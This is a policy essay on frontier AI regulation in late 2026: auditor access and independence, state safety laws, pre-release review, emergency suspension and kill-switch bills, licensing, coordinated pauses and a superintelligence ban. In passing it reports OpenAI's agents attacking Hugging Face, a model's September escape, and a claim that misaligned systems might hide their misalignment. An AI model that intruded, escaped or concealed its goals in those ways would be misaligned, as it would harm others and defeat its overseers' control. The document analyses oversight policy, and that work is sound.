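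An auditor's access to records matters as much as its independence. Suppose a framework requires 200 safety checks a year and the developer skipped ten. An auditor who examines 20 of the 200 at random has about a 66% chance of finding at least one skipped check, and examining 60 raises that to 97%. If the developer chooses which records the auditor sees, the chance could be zero in both cases.

In Illinois, auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer may make them read the material on its premises and restrict their notes. These restrictions protect real secrets but make it harder for auditors to recheck a claim or defend a finding that the developer disputes.

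The people with the best technical knowledge of frontier models mostly work for the developers or used to. The act requires the auditor to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. A strict rule against past connections to developers would exclude many of these people, but a loose rule would let them audit decisions they had helped to make. Requiring a gap of a few years between working for a developer and auditing it would be a reasonable compromise, although their knowledge could be out of date by then.

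Illinois requires audit results to be more public than they are in many private audits. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. But the developer makes the redactions, and the act lets the state's emergency agency and Attorney General see the report "with redactions". Another section exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some of them. If officials can see only the redacted version, they can't easily tell whether the developer removed a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

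The act is weakest on liability. The lead auditor has to sign the report, but the act's penalties apply only to developers. A careless auditor might be sued under other laws or lose clients, but under the present rules an auditor could also lose clients by being strict. Some personal or corporate liability for negligent reports would balance the pressure to be lenient. Too much liability could drive competent auditors away or make them qualify every sentence, particularly while they have few agreed standards to cite in their defence.

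California's two newer laws may help ensure that auditors are competent and independent. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, which will have to show suitable expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the laws could give Illinois developers a list of credible auditors to choose from, but neither obliges any developer to hire one.

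### Government testers and private ones

Governments have strong reasons to do some of the testing themselves. They hold classified knowledge about weapons that most private firms can't obtain, and a tester needs it to judge whether a model's advice would work. A public institute doesn't depend on developers for contracts, and a law can give it the right to demand access. It can also apply the same test to every company, as AISI has done with its simulated network.

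However, public institutes have their own conflicts of interest. Governments buy AI for defence and want their domestic industry to succeed, and a minister can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities. Institutes also struggle to match developers' salaries, and an understaffed agency may end up relying on the company's own engineers, as happened in aviation.

Private testers can hire faster and specialise. When there are several, they also compete on methods, and a disagreement between two teams can reveal a faulty test. Irregular and METR have both produced evidence about OpenAI's models that the public would not otherwise have. But private testers need access, income and future invitations, and concern about invitations affected parts of METR's report on the July attack.

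The evidence from Gujarat supports combining private auditors with a public body that assigns them, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their work. Raising the money should not be difficult, since New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their acts. Repeating the work is more practical than in finance, where thousands of companies need an audit every year. Probably only a handful of AI developers exceed the thresholds for computing power and revenue, so a government institute could recheck the most important tests for all of them. The government would continue to run classified tests for weapons in any case.

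### Enforcement and implementation to December 2026

As of early December 2026, only the European rules and SB 53 required risk assessments from developers. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom Europe appointed in June, according to The Next Web.

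In California, the Attorney General's suit against OpenAI asks for civil penalties and an injunction, but the court has not yet ruled on the allegations. The state's emergency office must publish its first summary of critical safety incidents by January 2027, and the Attorney General must produce a similar report on whistleblower complaints. These reports should give outsiders the first official indication of how many incidents meet the statutory definition. Because the reports will be anonymized and combine all developers, readers may not learn which companies had the incidents. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature by January 2027 on whether the definition of a frontier model is still appropriate.

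On January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, Illinois will start requiring each large developer to file a disclosure statement that identifies the developer, its main owners and its contacts. A developer that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's office will publish its first annual report in 2028, and Illinois's agency will publish its first in 2029.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the verification bill became law on September 9. It takes effect in January 2027, and California has until January 2028 to certify the first organisations. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors that same month, so the first audits may begin before any certified organisation has a track record to judge it by.

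Federal action could change this timetable. All three states let a developer meet at least the incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent federal standard that state officials have approved. Illinois will approve one only if it also requires independent audits. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weaker federal statute could remove California's requirements without replacing them.

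## Measures proposed to prevent catastrophe

The American state laws require developers to describe and report catastrophic risks, but they give officials no power to suspend a dangerous model. Legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed stronger measures. The table lists the main ones, starting with the least restrictive.

| Measure | What triggers it | Step towards harm that it blocks | Main cost |
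|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Harm that a court can trace to a company | Careless design and release | Lawsuits, premiums and the loss of some useful products |
| Access limits and security rules | Tests that show a dangerous capability | An attacker's use or theft of the model | Less use by researchers and defenders |
| Review before release | A new or heavily modified model | Public release of a dangerous model | Weeks of delay, and expert government staff |
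| Emergency suspension | A finding of imminent danger, or an incident | Continued use of a dangerous model | Disruption for everyone who relies on it |
| Licensing | No evidence of danger; the developer has to show safety | Training or release without permission | Delay, and great power for one agency |
| Coordinated slowing | Signs that capabilities are outpacing safeguards | Arrival of a capability before defences are ready | Delayed benefits, and ground lost to developers who do not join |
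| Ban on superintelligence | A judgement that no safeguard would be enough | Creation of the system | Every benefit the system could have brought |

### Liability and insurance

A company that expects to pay for the harm its product causes has a reason to make the product safer. American courts can already hear negligence claims against AI developers, but it is often unclear who is responsible when an AI agent acts on its own. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two bills that would settle part of this question. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would both let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

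Senators have also discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then act on poor precautions before anyone was hurt, which an ordinary lawsuit rarely allows.

Liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, who usually knows the system best. The main objection is that no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, and its developer owns $100 billion in assets. A safeguard that costs $2 billion and halves the chance would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would reduce the developer's expected payments only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, so a developer that considered only its own money would not buy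 it.

Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer can inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. American nuclear operators have to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund after a major accident, which together cover about $16 billion. If a catastrophe caused $1 trillion in damage, an AI insurer with a similar limit would have no financial reason to care about the other $984 billion. It would also have no record of past losses from which to calculate a premium.

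Supporters of liability can reply that it applies to the smaller incidents that come before a catastrophe. If every intrusion like the one at Hugging Face led to a large payment, developers would have a stronger reason to fix the isolation failures behind it. This is plausible for failures that give a warning, but liability does little to prevent a disaster that comes without smaller incidents first.

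### Access limits and security rules

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft so they could repair flaws in important software. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, describes this project in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*.

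The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on June 12 the US government issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) says that the controls blocked access "temporarily".

Little is known about what the directive achieved, and no public evidence shows that it prevented an attack. Nationality is a poor guide to how dangerous a user is, since an American criminal would have kept access while a British hospital's security team lost it. Ball estimates that foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier developers, so an order that applied to employees could have slowed safety work on the same models. The clearest lesson is that the executive branch can already cut off access to a model without a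 new AI statute, and that export-control law exempts most such orders from ordinary court review.

Security rules address the theft of a model's weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch it off. Rob Wiblin argues in 80,000 Hours' *The Congress that could decide AI* that the Chinese government may be stealing weights from American companies, and that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. He offers no documented case, but the precaution is worth taking even if theft is fairly unlikely, because a theft would defeat most of the other measures in the table.

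Critics of access limits point out that open-weight models soon catch up, so any limit is temporary. A delay is still useful if defenders use the time, as the companies that patched their software did. The case for delay is weaker in biology, because defenders cannot fix the human body's vulnerabilities in six months.

### Review before release

In an executive order of June 2, President Trump asked agencies to set up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would make review compulsory, according to MeriTalk.

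Under that bill, a developer would give the National Security Agency (NSA) its model and information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which it could extend once by another 30. The developer would then generally have to implement the agency's recommendations before release. The same process would apply after a substantial modification.

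In thirty days, testers can repeat a simulated network attack many times, but a laboratory trial with novices takes many months. For biological weapons, the reviewers would therefore have to rely on written tests, expert judgement and older trials.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government, but the government may lack the capacity too. If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Without this clause, officials could block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, but with it, an understaffed agency would let models through unexamined, and developers would have some reason to submit models when reviewers were busiest. A better rule might let a court extend the deadline if the agency showed that the developer had withheld information or that early results were alarming.

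Developers also worry about losing time to competitors. If open models are about six months behind closed ones, a full 60-day review would use up about a third of that lead. Like any safeguard that applies only at release, the review would also not protect against dangers that arise during testing.

### Emergency suspension

Two bills that reporters often mention together would affect emergency powers, but congressional documents show that they are separate texts. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a draft for public comment "before the bill is formally introduced" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The text, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a blank for the bill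 number. It also covers subjects such as the workforce, education and research. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

On July 23 the two representatives and four colleagues introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They had developed it "as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. The bill is pending, and part of it came from the Great American AI Act, which is a draft.

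Three proposals would let the government stop a model in an emergency:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | An incident that has already happened |
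| Harm required | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; none for loss of control |
| How a developer can object | A hearing, then the courts | In court | A petition within 48 hours, then the courts |
| Status | Referred to committees in July | Private draft | Introduced in July |

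The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the secretary would issue orders under the FRONTIER Act. The secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts 45 days, on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. The two orders could therefore run for a total of 135 days before the secretary had to make a fresh finding to renew.

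*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets an order apply to a whole model or only to particular users or purposes. An order extends by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. The secretary must state the conditions for ending the order and lift it once the developer meets them. At a hearing, the secretary bears the burden of justifying the order.

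The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to provide some of the evidence. Unlike an Illinois auditor, a verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows its own framework. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This should attract firms to a risky business, but it would remove one of the main penalties for careless work.

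Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to ask a judge to suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and every other federal agency would lose the power to impose one. Involving a judge offers protection against politically motivated orders, but it could delay a suspension, and judges have little experience of weighing test results for AI models. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in how hard it is to suspend its own models. The FRONTIER Act would likewise make its own procedure the only federal route to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Either proposal could therefore prevent a repeat of the June directive if the government's reason was a risk of that kind.

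*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is narrower in that the secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred. But it is also broader, because "loss of control" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no damage results. A secretary could therefore lawfully order action over a trivial malfunction, although the action must be proportionate.

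The bill would also require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system. It would have officials consider intermediate steps, such as slowing the system down, disabling one capability or returning to an earlier version. Such steps matter because a sudden shutdown could do damage if hospitals or power companies relied on the model. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and Lieu accepts that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI kill switch bill*.

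None of these powers would have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which ended more than a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. The government could only have restricted what OpenAI did afterwards. A rule that developers must be able to stop a system would not prevent a two-hour delay like the one California alleges in the September 20 escape, unless it also set a time limit.

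Fines alone might not make developers comply. The FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for defying an order equals about four hours of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### Licensing, or regulating the company

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model. Officials would no longer bear the burden of proving that a model is dangerous. The usual comparison is with the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

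Ball rejects the comparison with drugs. A drug has a stated use that a trial can test, while the risks of a general-purpose model are so varied that he doubts one body could understand them all. He also expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the licensing body. He thinks an agency that could refuse permission for a technology used throughout the economy would hold too much power. He prefers transparency rules, government testing for national-security risks, and private organisations that check developers' claims.

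His objection is strong against a licence that covers everything a model might do, but weaker against one that covers only a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and includes fixed deadlines and a right of appeal. Power is also concentrated without a licence, because a few executives now decide which risks to take and the public cannot appeal their decisions.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. The rules would apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's danger increasingly depends on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a threshold based on training soon becomes a poor guide. They also argue that many risks come from a company's conduct, such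 as how it guards its research secrets or watches for sabotage by insiders.

This approach would suit a field with five to ten frontier developers in the United States, and it could cover models that a company uses only internally. It would miss a small group that built a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act combines the two methods, with a basic threshold for training computation and higher tiers for spending and revenue. It classes a developer as "large" only if the developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would therefore avoid that tier's duties, including the annual audit, although it could still receive an emergency order.

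Small companies fear that any of these systems would entrench the large ones. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earned $20 billion and 20% at one that earned $100 million. High thresholds mostly address this concern for today's small firms. They are less helpful to a firm that is about to cross the threshold, and they do less to ease the suspicion that incumbents will shape the rules. Anthropic's draft would apply to Anthropic itself, but it would also override some state laws that the company now has to follow.

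### Slowing down together

Slowing development would give testers, regulators and defenders more time with each generation of models. Wiblin argues that this matters most while models are around human level, because developers could still check the models' work and study their behaviour. If companies rush past that point, he thinks they will more likely than not build superintelligent systems that are misaligned and able to hide it. He is an advocate, and as the survey results show, many experts would put the danger much lower.

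Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei proposed in his September essay that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that governments then cooperate internationally. Anthropic did not commit to either step. Industry coordination depends on competitors, which raises antitrust issues.

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several developers agreed to delay their next models, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict supply, even if their aim was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, and rejected the argument that the ban protected public safety. The law has a sensible purpose here, since companies could use safety as a pretext for keeping prices high or holding back a rival.

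Supporters of pacing answer the antitrust objection by noting that a company can pause alone and that companies can jointly ask Congress for rules. Congress could also exempt agreements that a public agency supervises, or let the agency set the pace itself. The objection is therefore a good argument against a private agreement but a poor one against a public rule.

Some developers have already paused some work voluntarily. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful actions) for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the escape on September 20, OpenAI paused other work with its most capable models. In November, Anthropic delayed a new model by six weeks.

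These pauses show that a developer can stop for weeks and survive commercially. There is much less evidence that they reduced risk. OpenAI restarted its largest run 23 days before the September escape, so the first pause did not end the problem. It may, however, have helped the company detect the escape quickly. No outside body has compared the safeguards before and after the pauses. A regulator could learn from the next pause by asking the developer to state in advance what it intends to fix, then testing whether it has done so before training resumes.

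Competition with China is the most common argument against slowing down. In AISI's simulated attack, a leading Chinese open model did about as well as an American model released seven months earlier. If the American lead were really seven months, and China did not slow down, a six-week pause would use up about a fifth of it and a seven-month pause all of it. The argument is much stronger against a long unilateral halt than against a short pause. It also assumes that Chinese developers progress independently. To the extent that they copy or steal American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and better security would protect the lead more than speed would.

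A longer halt would need an agreement with China and a way to verify it. Wiblin thinks stricter chip controls would strengthen America's position in negotiations. The controls could also convince Chinese leaders that the United States wants to stay ahead rather than slow down, which would make an agreement harder to reach. The advocacy group Irreplaceable is campaigning to halt all frontier development, according to the Associated Press.

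### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. The two introduced it in both houses later that month, according to Crowell & Moring. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies could be dissolved, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders' office.

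The most serious practical difficulty is defining which systems the ban covers. In the sponsors' summary, it covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Frontier models already score above experts on written biology questions and solve hard problems in programming and mathematics, so a court could conclude that the ban covers models already on sale. The definition also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, an ability that nobody could safely test by experiment.

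A ban based on what a finished system can do also takes effect late, because developers must build the system before anyone can measure its capabilities. Banning an earlier step would avoid this delay. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, until safeguards are in place. That threshold is hard to measure too, as the dispute over Anthropic's research acceleration showed.

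Opponents add that a ban would sacrifice possible benefits, such as new medicines, and that other countries might continue development. To address the second concern, the bill's sponsors want the United States to pursue international agreements and export controls. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, they also argue that the companies promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused some training weeks earlier, but the sponsors are right that a company can end a voluntary pause at any time.

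The case for a ban rests on irreversibility. Courts can compensate victims of a bad product and officials can suspend a dangerous model, but neither would be possible after humans had permanently lost control. People who think that outcome reasonably likely will accept a crudely defined ban with large drawbacks, while those who think it extremely unlikely will not. No current test can show which group is right.

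### When expert disagreement changes the decision

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whether disagreement about the risk matters depends on the preventive measure, as with the $1 billion and $50 billion safeguards in the discussion of expert estimates.

Suppose a $2 billion measure would halve the chance of a $1 trillion loss. It would save an expected $5 billion if that chance is 1%, as one expert estimates, but only $0.5 billion if it is 0.1%, as another estimates. The measure is therefore worth its cost on the first estimate but not the second, and it breaks even at a probability of 0.4%.

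| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Expected saving at 1% | Expected saving at 0.1% | Does the disagreement matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | Half | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No, it passes at both |
| $2 billion | Half | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| $2 billion | One-tenth | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | No, it fails at both |
| $200 billion | Half | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | No, it fails at both |

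The first row could represent incident reporting or a security audit, and the last row could represent a long halt to development. In the second row, a regulator who gave both experts equal weight would use a probability of 0.55% and adopt the measure, because it would save $2.75 billion. The third row shows that the measure's effectiveness matters as much as the size of the risk. Experts argue a lot about the probability of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has measured how much of the risk a given safeguard removes.

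The result changes again if the loss is a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute's median estimates of the probability of such a loss by 2030 were 0.08% and 1%, depending on the pace of progress. If each life is valued at only $1 million, the loss is $800 trillion. Halving the risk would then be worth $320 billion at the lower probability, so even the measure that costs $200 billion would be worth its cost.

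This perhaps makes strong measures too easy to justify, because with a loss that large, even a tiny guessed effect can support almost any measure. If the $2 billion measure removed only a thousandth of the risk, it would save an expected $8 billion at a probability of 1% and $0.64 billion at 0.08%, so whether it was worth its cost would again depend on the probability. A measure could even increase the risk, for instance if a pause put a more careless developer in the lead. Before adopting an expensive measure, a regulator therefore needs evidence that the danger is real and that the measure works.

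### What experts and Congress might support

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) describes a three-round online Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. In the study, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of legal and policy measures were as ways to make a catastrophe less likely.

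The experts were not optimistic about any approach. They rated most categories as uncertain on both criteria and became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The highest-rated categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The lowest-rated were mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. They also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend measures that do not need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws.

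A panel can rate a measure "uncertain" either because every member considers it mediocre or because some strongly favor it and others oppose it. A regulator should seek a better measure in the first case and have the panel identify what its members disagree about in the second.

The ratings also combine desirability with political feasibility. A highly desirable measure can be politically hopeless, and feasibility changes with events. The experts answered more than a year before the Hugging Face attack, and before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. Illinois has since made audits compulsory, a measure in one of the categories the panel rated least promising. The forecast about Congress has held so far. The panel had only 24 members, all based in the United States, so its ratings are better evidence of informed opinion in early 2025 than of which measures would work.

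The election in November 2026 improved the prospects for federal legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches might attract that much support, but that rules strong enough to slow development would not.

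Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard, and would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors.
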